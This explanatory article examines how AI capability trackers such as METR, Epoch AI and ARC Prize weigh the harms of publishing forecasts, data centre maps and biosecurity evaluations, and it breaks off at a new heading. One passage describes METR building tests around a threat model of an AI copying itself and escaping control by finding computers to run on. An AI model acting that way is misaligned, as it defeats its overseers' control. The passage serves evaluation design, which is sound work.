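# The risks of publishing AI capability forecasts, and how forecasting organisations handle them

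## What AI capability trackers publish, and how a publication can do harm

An AI capability tracker is an organisation that measures or forecasts what artificial intelligence systems can do and publishes the results. Several of the best-known trackers are nonprofits, including METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, while the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Their figures have practical effects. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading AI developers have committed to measuring specific abilities of their models and using the results to decide which safeguards the models need. Governments, journalists and investors also read the trackers' figures.

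The same published figure can alert a minister to a risk, give an investor a reason to fund the next model, and show a company how far it has fallen behind a rival. Criminals could use some figures to choose a tool. A tracker has to decide what to release before it knows who will use it, and the difficulty of that decision depends a good deal on the kind of output.

### Six kinds of output

The trackers publish benchmark scores, fitted trends, databases of inputs, surveys and expert forecasts, scenarios, and dangerous-capability evaluations.

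A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must explore, work out how things behave and settle on a goal with few rewards to guide it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test software, at a cost of $26,000. High scores do not show that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work, according to a summary in its *Publications*. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the best scores on its index of general capability.

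The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also provides an example of a fitted trend, a line through the measurements of successive models. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

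Databases of inputs record the chips, data centres, electricity and money that developers put into AI. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI published an estimate about Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Surveys and expert forecasts are based on what people report or believe. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers were that the tools had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large. The Forecasting Research Institute, another nonprofit, asks specialists and experienced forecasters for probabilities of future events.

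A scenario is a dated story about how events might unfold. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a widely read one, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up. Scenarios and measurements influence one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, cites research for *AI 2027* as a source of the hypothesis that automated research would speed up progress, and offers a statistical method for detecting such an acceleration in the data.

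Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. METR builds them from a story of how something very bad might happen, its co-founder Beth Barnes told the podcast host Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. It asks which activities a model would have to carry out for the story to come true, then turns them into tasks that it can run repeatedly. If the story is about a model that copies itself and escapes control, one such activity is finding computers to run on. Ordinary benchmarks are often not designed around a particular danger. In a recent cybersecurity example, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI has limited the model to approved security customers.

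### From task times to a yearly factor

Forecasters can easily extend METR's time horizon into the future. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is therefore not the length of time that an AI system can work alone, though people often read it that way.

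Kwa and colleagues first measured how long tasks take people. Their original paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took (an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt). The researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no usable human time.

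AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model with software that lets it use tools and act step by step. METR now runs each agent six times on every task and counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance.

The third step fits a curve to the results. For each agent the researchers estimate two numbers, *h* and *β*, in the formula

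p(success) = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. As *t* increases, the bracket goes from positive to negative, and the predicted chance of success falls from near one towards zero. The number *β* sets how steeply it falls. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

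The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter at 80% than at 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% is far from reliable on two-hour tasks. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

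METR plots the horizons of many models against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes in the original paper. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon grows by about the same factor each year. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, the number of days the horizon takes to double.

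A doubling time of *D* days means 365 / *D* doublings a year, so the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 365 / *D*. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, which is roughly sevenfold growth. METR (2026) published the doubling times below in January, before it corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March. The yearly factors are calculated from them.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
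|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth. METR's uncertainty range for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 days, which implies about an elevenfold increase in a year, to 161 days, which implies about a fivefold increase.

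These measurements become a capability trend forecast, a statement of how AI capability will change over time, when someone extends the trend line. METR's January table gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. A month of human work is 167 hours, which is about 31 times as long, or almost five doublings. A month-long horizon would arrive about 15 months after that model's release on the trend since 2024, 21 months after on the trend since 2023, and 32 months after on the trend since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend in the same way with data from early 2025 and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. They warned that the trend could change and that real work may differ from their tasks. METR also marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

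### What the trackers want, and who pays them

The trackers do not share one view of faster AI development, so they would not all draw up the same list of harms.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Its stated mission is to publish evidence for the public, governments and companies about capabilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It is funded mostly by donations, from donors including The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

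Epoch AI, founded in 2022, has a different stance. It offers data and analysis to policymakers, researchers and the public, and stresses in *For press* that it advocates no policy. In *Funders*, it describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and its staff as split. It also acknowledges there that some of its projects may advance the state of the art, such as the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI. Most of its money comes from grants. The biggest source by far is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, whose listed grants since June 2022 total about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also does contract work. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It holds part of its reserves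 in semiconductor and AI shares.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to accelerating the development of Artificial General Intelligence", by which it means systems that adapt to new situations and solve new problems as efficiently as people do. It wants its benchmarks to steer researchers towards the most important obstacles, and it says it hopes to guide industry and regulators too. In 2025 it ran a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. Its co-founders, Mike Knoop and François Chollet, were its only funders in 2024. Five AI laboratories later sponsored ARC-AGI-3, on terms that ARC Prize says give donors no influence over scoring. In *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, however, the foundation offers donors influence over the direction of frontier research.

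ARC Prize also openly welcomes companies quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches and, in the case of some startups, when raising money. METR, which exists to give early warning, might well see the same use of its own figures as a worrying side effect. Trackers that do worry about this usually call the harm an "acceleration cost", meaning the harm a publication does by speeding up AI development.

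### True information that does harm

Much of what trackers publish is dual use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. Biology is the standard comparison, since the knowledge that produces vaccines can also help produce weapons. But dual use is a loose label that does not explain how a text leads to harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers more precise terms in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excludes harm caused by false information.

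Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what passes from the sender to the receiver. Four of his types bear on AI forecasting.

A data hazard is a set of specific details that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A tracker would create one if it released the full record of a test in which a model broke into a computer system, including the commands that worked. Publishing the exact layout of a data centre's power supply might also create one.

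An idea hazard can cause harm without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which alone may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He adds that showing something is possible sometimes provides valuable information in itself. The count of 81 Firefox flaws is an idea hazard because anyone with a strong model and bad intentions can learn from it that looking for flaws in browsers is worth the effort, even though it doesn't give them a working attack.

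Attention hazards arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and a publication that points to the most potent ones shortens the search. Epoch AI publishes a version of its index for cybersecurity alone. Even if every score behind it were already public, a ranking would spare a criminal the work of comparing models. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic create a similar problem, because they suggest that the topic is valuable.

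A signalling hazard is the risk of harm from what a publication reveals about whoever publishes it. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks, and society then loses their work. Good economists or statisticians could avoid forecasting very powerful AI for the same reason. Governments' forecasts can also reveal too much. If a state institute forecast a decisive military capability within two years, rival states would learn what that government's experts believe, and they might act on that even if they thought the forecast was poor.

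Calling something an information hazard does not imply that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater.

### Three routes to harm

A publication can do harm most directly through misuse, when a reader uses a detail, an idea or a pointer from it to attack someone. Dangerous-capability evaluations are the obvious source, but databases of inputs such as data centres can also be misused, because data centres are physical targets.

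When companies or states compete to build stronger AI, a measurement of who leads and by how much may prompt one of them to spend more or cut short its safety testing, even if no reader is malicious. Bostrom describes a related category, the competitiveness hazard, in which information strengthens a competitor without anyone intending harm. His discussion of military research is closer to the worry about AI. If each side can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from the other, a country that develops new generations faster does not extend its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. A competitor might see a reason to race in Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison of computing budgets, which reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

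The last way a forecast can do harm is by becoming a target. A company might read that AI should manage month-long projects by a certain date, adopt that date as its goal, and raise money to meet it. If the forecast then proves right partly because people acted on it, it was self-fulfilling. Benchmarks can also become targets, and ARC Prize intends its own to. Bostrom's definition doesn't fit this case well, because it concerns true information and a forecast is not yet true or false when it is published. A correct forecast normally counts in favour of the forecaster's method, but if developers used the forecast as their schedule, some of the credit belongs to them.

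## Deciding which details could help someone misuse AI or attack its infrastructure

A single capability report can hold a harmless chart and a dangerous appendix, so a tracker that worries about misuse has to judge its details one at a time. Four questions help, in this order:

1. Who could use this detail to do harm?
2. What could they do with it that they could not do before?
3. How many defenders need it, and could they act on it?
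4. Could the tracker release it in a coarser form?

If no plausible bad actor would gain anything from a detail, the tracker can publish it without further checks, and this will be the usual outcome. Making details less precise comes last because it also leaves defenders less well informed and makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

### Who gains more from disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out most of the reasoning behind such a test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which examines when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would prevent the misuse.

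In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model. It released the model in stages because it feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected, using arguments from computer security, that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy copying it was.

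Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with computer security makes openness look better than it is. When a researcher reveals a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Few other fields can fix flaws so easily. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building. Some published information doesn't help defenders at all. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

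How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can follow a method but could not have invented it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers may already know the method, and a person with no technical training cannot apply it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight mostly helps groups that are already capable, working code helps less capable ones, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train it.

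The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people would start working on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from these considerations that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

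That conclusion is about research that teaches people how to build something, and it applies only partly to measurements. An attacker can do very little with a score or a growth rate. The hard cases for trackers are the supporting material and the figures that point an attacker to an opportunity.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers should choose the publication policy they would want the whole field to follow. They would therefore disregard the common argument that publishing does no harm because a rival will soon publish the same thing. If researchers relied on that argument, five trackers could each justify publishing by pointing to the other four. Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the claim that a publication adds little to the existing literature. That seems too strict for a plain fact, since withholding a number already in the newspapers protects nobody. It is more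 convincing for a compilation, which can be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense even when every entry is public.

### When a cyber capability will spread

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. Defenders and attackers can both use the estimate to predict when such models might become capable of a new type of attack. If the best commercial model first manages one in January, a downloadable model may manage it between May and August.

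States with their own cyber teams hardly need an estimate of when models they can download and run privately will be good enough for attacks, because they can test the models themselves. The estimate is more useful to moderately skilled criminals who now use a commercial service and risk losing their accounts. They could also test new models as they are released, though this would take some time. The estimate is also a small attention hazard, since it could draw attackers' attention to running their own models.

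Publishing the lag before downloadable models catch up with the leading ones helps hospitals, banks, utilities and software makers decide how quickly to fix old systems. Hardly any of them could measure it themselves. Several months' warning also gives them enough time to write a patch that takes weeks. The exception is equipment that nobody can easily update, and its owners need the warning most. The figure also helps people judge what a restricted release achieves. If the same lag held for finding software flaws, OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers would give defenders 4 to 7 months to find and fix flaws before a downloadable model could be used to look for them. The lag is an average across a set of test tasks, though, so a particular skill could spread sooner or later.

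The Institute could have written "less than a year" instead. That would have told criminals almost as much, but a hospital choosing between this year's budget and next year's would have lost the detail it needed. Hiding which models it had tested would also achieve little, since only a handful of Chinese developers release leading open-weight models. By contrast, criminals could use a breakdown of which downloadable model was best at each type of attack to choose a tool, while most defenders would do the same patching with or without it. The few security firms that could use the breakdown can get it privately.

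### A public map of data centres

A weakness in a building can't be patched overnight the way a flaw in software can. In November 2025, Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database of large AI data centres. It wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the database is meant to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of the construction. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told the news site 404 Media that a public resource seemed a good thing because insiders have a lot of proprietary data and many other people have none (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

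The hub started with 13 sites in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered to customers worldwide. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put the hub's coverage at 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites were still American. Staff estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost, and track its construction in annotated satellite images. Anyone may download the whole dataset and reuse it with credit, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

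Four months after the launch, data centres came under military attack, which Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls a new front in war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three sites of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The company said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

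A state that can fly drones across a border can also find a large data centre, and Brookings notes that data centres are costly to conceal. In April 2026 a senior officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi in a video. It showed a blurred satellite view of the campus, then sharp night-vision footage, with a caption saying that the Guard could see what Google had hidden (The Next Web, 2026). The claim is plausible, although propaganda is weak evidence of what an army knows.

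Small groups without satellites or spies are the likelier readers in the Goldilocks zone. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, warned that political and economic grievances could soon lead individuals to attack the AI sector. On 3 January 2026 a German anarchist group burned cables connected to a power station in Berlin, cut off about 45,000 households, and gave AI's demand for energy as one of its reasons. The city's energy senator said the attackers had probably used public data to choose the site, and that policymakers would have to put security before transparency, but the group claimed that the cables were "not publicly documented". Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports both statements. Neither is enough to establish whether the group used public data, because the senator had to explain the blackout and the group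 had reason to make itself look resourceful.

A group planning to attack a data centre could already have found most of the sites in Epoch AI's hub. Google publishes a directory of its own data centres, companies announce new ones, and local authorities put many permits online. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists several other public collections, though they vary in completeness and accuracy. The hub also lets readers compare sites by computing power, owner and construction progress, which might matter to someone choosing a target. Epoch AI takes most of its material from public sources, but it also pays for new satellite pictures and sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones. Anything it learns only from those was not public before.

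Few defenders need the map for security, because each owner already knows where its buildings are. Hardening them is expensive, and Brookings doubts that the available measures would reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones. The hub is mostly useful outside security, because it lets the public see what companies are building and how much electricity it will use. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures with company announcements at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both. It also suggests that such pictures could help governments verify a future agreement on AI. Its report is not a wholly independent endorsement, because the author had contributed to Epoch AI's hub. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude benefits outside security from their framework. The hub probably does slightly more harm than good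 for security, but the case for publishing it looks strong once the benefits of public scrutiny are included.

Epoch AI could still withhold some detail by delaying the close-up pictures or leaving the labels off them. This would take away more of what an attacker might want than moving a marker on the map by a few miles. Moving the marker would be pointless, because anyone can find a building that large from local news. Most readers only need the totals for each site and quarter, but without the labelled pictures the estimates would be harder to check. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because it had misidentified the cooling equipment, and outsiders can catch a mistake like that only if they can see the equipment.

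Epoch AI describes at length how it compares its estimates with permits and company statements. Neither its methodology nor its launch announcement mentions a security review, though it may have carried one out without saying so. Given the attacks of 2026, Epoch AI could publish a short statement of which details it leaves out and who decides, which would take very little effort.

### Biological forecasts

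Trackers have the most reason for caution in biology, because defence is so hard. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine. When no treatment exists, publishing how to make a pathogen helps attackers but does little for defenders.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities, which on their own are nearly useless to an attacker because they don't include a method for causing harm. Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 1%, or 3% if AI models gain a certain skill. A terrorist couldn't use those numbers to make a weapon, but health ministries could use them to decide how much to spend on vaccines and surveillance, and AI developers could use them to decide which skill to guard against.

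The main risk comes from the reasons forecasters give for their probabilities. A virologist who explains why she gave an event a 3% probability may name the step in making a weapon that is about to become easier. The wording of a question can also reveal dangerous information if it describes a route to an epidemic that few people have thought about. A forecasting organisation can reduce both risks by defining events by their effects, such as the number of deaths, and by publishing only a summary of the reasons, checked by a biosecurity specialist. It can share the full explanations privately with the few dozen people who need them.

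Evaluations of AI models on biological tasks are harder to handle because the test questions and answers are often dangerous themselves. To show that a model can give expert laboratory advice, testers have to write questions that require such advice, and the process leaves them with a file of good answers.

### Three tiers

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts information from biological evaluations by who should see it, an approach called tiered reporting. The Forum drew up the tiers from discussions among experts and presents them as preliminary.

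The public tier includes the research question, the general field of biology, the type of test, the background of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Companies should report results on public benchmarks in full. They should also normally name the models they tested and show an example task, with any hazardous words removed.

The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. It includes fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of who might attack and how), in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques testers used to draw out more of a model's capabilities. If a threat is grave enough, most of the full threat model should be withheld even from these networks.

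Specific weaknesses in a model, the data that developers used to improve its biological skills, and private sets of test questions belong in the private tier. Only people who have to act on them, such as the developer or a national security agency, should see them. A company can share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time. The Forum gives 12 months as an example.

Many of these classifications depend on what the test finds. Naming the tested model is good practice, but the Forum would withhold the name if the test found a weakness that could seriously raise the risk of an attack. It would still name a model that is already public, because outside experts may then help fix the problem.

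The scheme suits an independent tracker less well than a company. Some of the Forum's reasons for keeping training data private are commercial, and a nonprofit with no product to protect should ignore those. A tracker may also lack the contacts to form a trusted network. If it only knows researchers at a few large laboratories, the second tier gives those laboratories information that their smaller rivals and the public do not have.

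### What outsiders need to judge a result

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite worry, that companies publish too little for anyone to judge their safety claims. They cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured evidence that its painkiller Vioxx endangered the heart. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two of the eight authors work at METR.

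Their reporting standard has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report should say which danger each test relates to, how many questions it has and who wrote its marking scheme, and give an example question with an answer. It should also name the exact model version, say which safeguards were active, and compare the model's scores with people's scores. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the report meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A high total shows only that the reporting is thorough, so a report on a badly designed test can still earn one.

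The standard's most useful criterion for readers is probably the one that asks companies to state what a score would prove. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company declares before testing that a score below 60%, which is what science undergraduates score, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be minor evidence that the model has those skills and would call for more tests. Without such a statement, a reader learns almost nothing from a score of 57%. The standard also asks companies to predict how models will perform in the near future, so a report that fully meets it contains a small capability forecast.

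STREAM and the Forum's tiers both call for an example question with dangerous words redacted. Both also call for the limitations to be made public, but they conflict on three other points.

The Forum shares full threat models only with trusted contacts, while a report that follows STREAM must publicly describe the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI skills that would matter. A general description could in principle satisfy both. But the sample text from McCaslin and colleagues also states the attackers' training, their budget and the class of agent they want to make, and some Forum members might well consider that a fully specified threat model.

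STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum also disagree about elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it tools or extra training. STREAM requires enough detail for readers to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort at elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum puts these details in its second tier, because attackers can use the same techniques that raise scores on dangerous questions. It admits that many experts want the details made public and that it found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach.

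The third conflict is over how much interpretation to publish. STREAM recommends that a company publicly explain how its evidence supports its conclusion, state what would prove the conclusion wrong and report notable disagreements. The Forum's scheme reserves most of the detailed interpretation of results for trusted experts.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave a hazardous detail out of its report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust the institute instead of checking the detail themselves, which is reasonable for the few details that really are dangerous.

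A harder problem arises when the amount published depends on the results. Some of the experts that the Forum consulted want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill, and the Forum accepts that a company may withhold most of the detail when the model has the skill. Each position is reasonable alone, but together they mean that the public learns most about tests with reassuring results and least about those with alarming ones. Omissions can also give information away. If a tracker publishes scores by topic every quarter and then leaves out a single topic, readers will notice the gap and know which topic to look into. Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression applies here. A tracker can avoid the problem by deciding before the first test which details it will never publish, whatever the results, and keeping to that decision.

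### Sorting an invented biology report

Suppose a nonprofit that tracks AI capabilities has tested the best available model every few months on 200 private questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The top score rose from 30% in January 2025 to 58% in September 2026, or 1.4 percentage points a month. If scores keep rising at that rate, a model will match the human specialists' average of 65% in February 2027. The nonprofit has also written an analysis of the questions that models still get wrong.

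| Part of the report | Public | Trusted experts | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | The line, its uncertainty and the projected date | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Scores | One overall score per model, and the specialists' average | Scores by topic | Any result that exposes an unfixed weakness in a particular model |
| Test questions | One question with hazardous words removed, and a note on whether it is typical | A few complete questions, for reviewers | The full set of questions and answers |
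| Failure analysis | Kinds of error with no bearing on weapons | Which laboratory skills the models still lack | Any way around a safeguard that the testers found |

The trend line is the easiest detail to decide on. An attacker could learn from it that waiting until February might help, but not what to do then. Health officials and AI developers need the same date to prepare. The tracker should still give the date as a range, perhaps the first half of 2027, because a straight line through a handful of test scores cannot pinpoint a month.

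The overall scores should also be public, because nobody could check the line without them. Readers could use scores by topic to work out which model to consult for each kind of laboratory problem, so those scores move up a tier. The questions stay private because some of the answers may be hazardous, and because developers could train their models on published questions, which would ruin the test. METR also keeps some of its tasks private.

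A tracker could most easily misjudge the failure analysis, because it sounds reassuring. A list of what the models cannot yet do also shows where an attacker would still need a human expert. The people who can use the analysis for defence are few and easy to identify, mainly safety staff at AI companies, government specialists and the firms that make DNA to order, so the tracker can send it to them directly. To meet STREAM's aims, the tracker could ask a security institute to read the analysis and confirm in the public report that it supports the conclusion.

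Someone applying the Forum's brief strictly might withhold even the projected date if it were very close, while someone applying STREAM strictly would want more of the method published. Writing the table still helps because it makes the tracker debate each detail separately, when it might otherwise debate whether the report as a whole is safe.

### Telling governments first

Computer security researchers have long told software makers about flaws and given them time to write patches before publishing. A tracker could likewise show its findings to a government before publishing them. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one such case. The unredacted text of a report on the vulnerability of American data centres circulated in the White House in the weeks before publication, according to its authors.

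Private disclosure works best when the recipient can fix something. If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer should hear first, because the developer can close the gap. A government may be the right recipient when the danger affects many companies at once, or when the remedy is something like guarding a site or buying vaccines. But no official can fix a general trend such as models getting better at biology, and keeping it secret for a year would mostly delay the hospitals and companies that also have to prepare.

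The length of the delay should depend on how fast the capability spreads. The Forum's example of 12 months would be too long in cybersecurity if open-weight models trail the frontier by only 4 to 7 months. By the time the public heard that a commercial model had a dangerous skill, criminals could have been running an open-weight model with the same skill for five months or more. A tracker that tells a government first should therefore set the publication date at the start and keep to it even if officials would like longer.

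A government agency that learns early about a new cyber capability may want to use it before anyone builds a defence. Telling one government also gives it a lead over the others, so a tracking organisation with staff and readers in several countries has to decide which government to tell first.

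## Judging whether a published measurement could intensify a race

A tracker that publishes to everyone at once avoids favouring one government, but it also lets all competitors see where they stand. Researchers have used formal models to study whether this makes competition more dangerous, and found that it depends on how close the race is, how much the rivals dislike each other, and how much luck affects who wins.

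### Two teams and three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

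A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when *µ* is large, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows all of them.

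Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.2.

With no information, each team chooses a safety level of *µ* / (*e* · *n*), where *n* is the number of teams. Here that is 2 / 2 = 1, so both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), which is half its capability here. The leader chooses 0.75 and the laggard 0.6. The leader wins with a score of 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

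With public information, the leader's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by *e*, or 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the laggard could beat it with a safety level of 0.19. The laggard would prefer that 19% chance of success to a defeat worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if the laggard would have to give up all its precautions to catch up, which happens when the leader's safety level is 0.3.

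Now suppose the laggard's capability is only 0.3. With public information, the leader can see that it is far ahead and take full precautions. With private information, it doesn't know this and still runs a 25% risk. Publishing both capabilities therefore raises the risk from 25% to 70% when the teams are close, and removes it when they are far apart.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams could have:

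| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's summary states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. The last row is an exception, and the paper's main text acknowledges that public information can be safer than private information at lower enmity. When *µ* is large, however, public information is worse. With private information, only a weak team is dangerous, so a dangerous winner requires both teams to be weak. With public information, it requires only that the two teams be close, which is more likely.

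### What changes when luck matters

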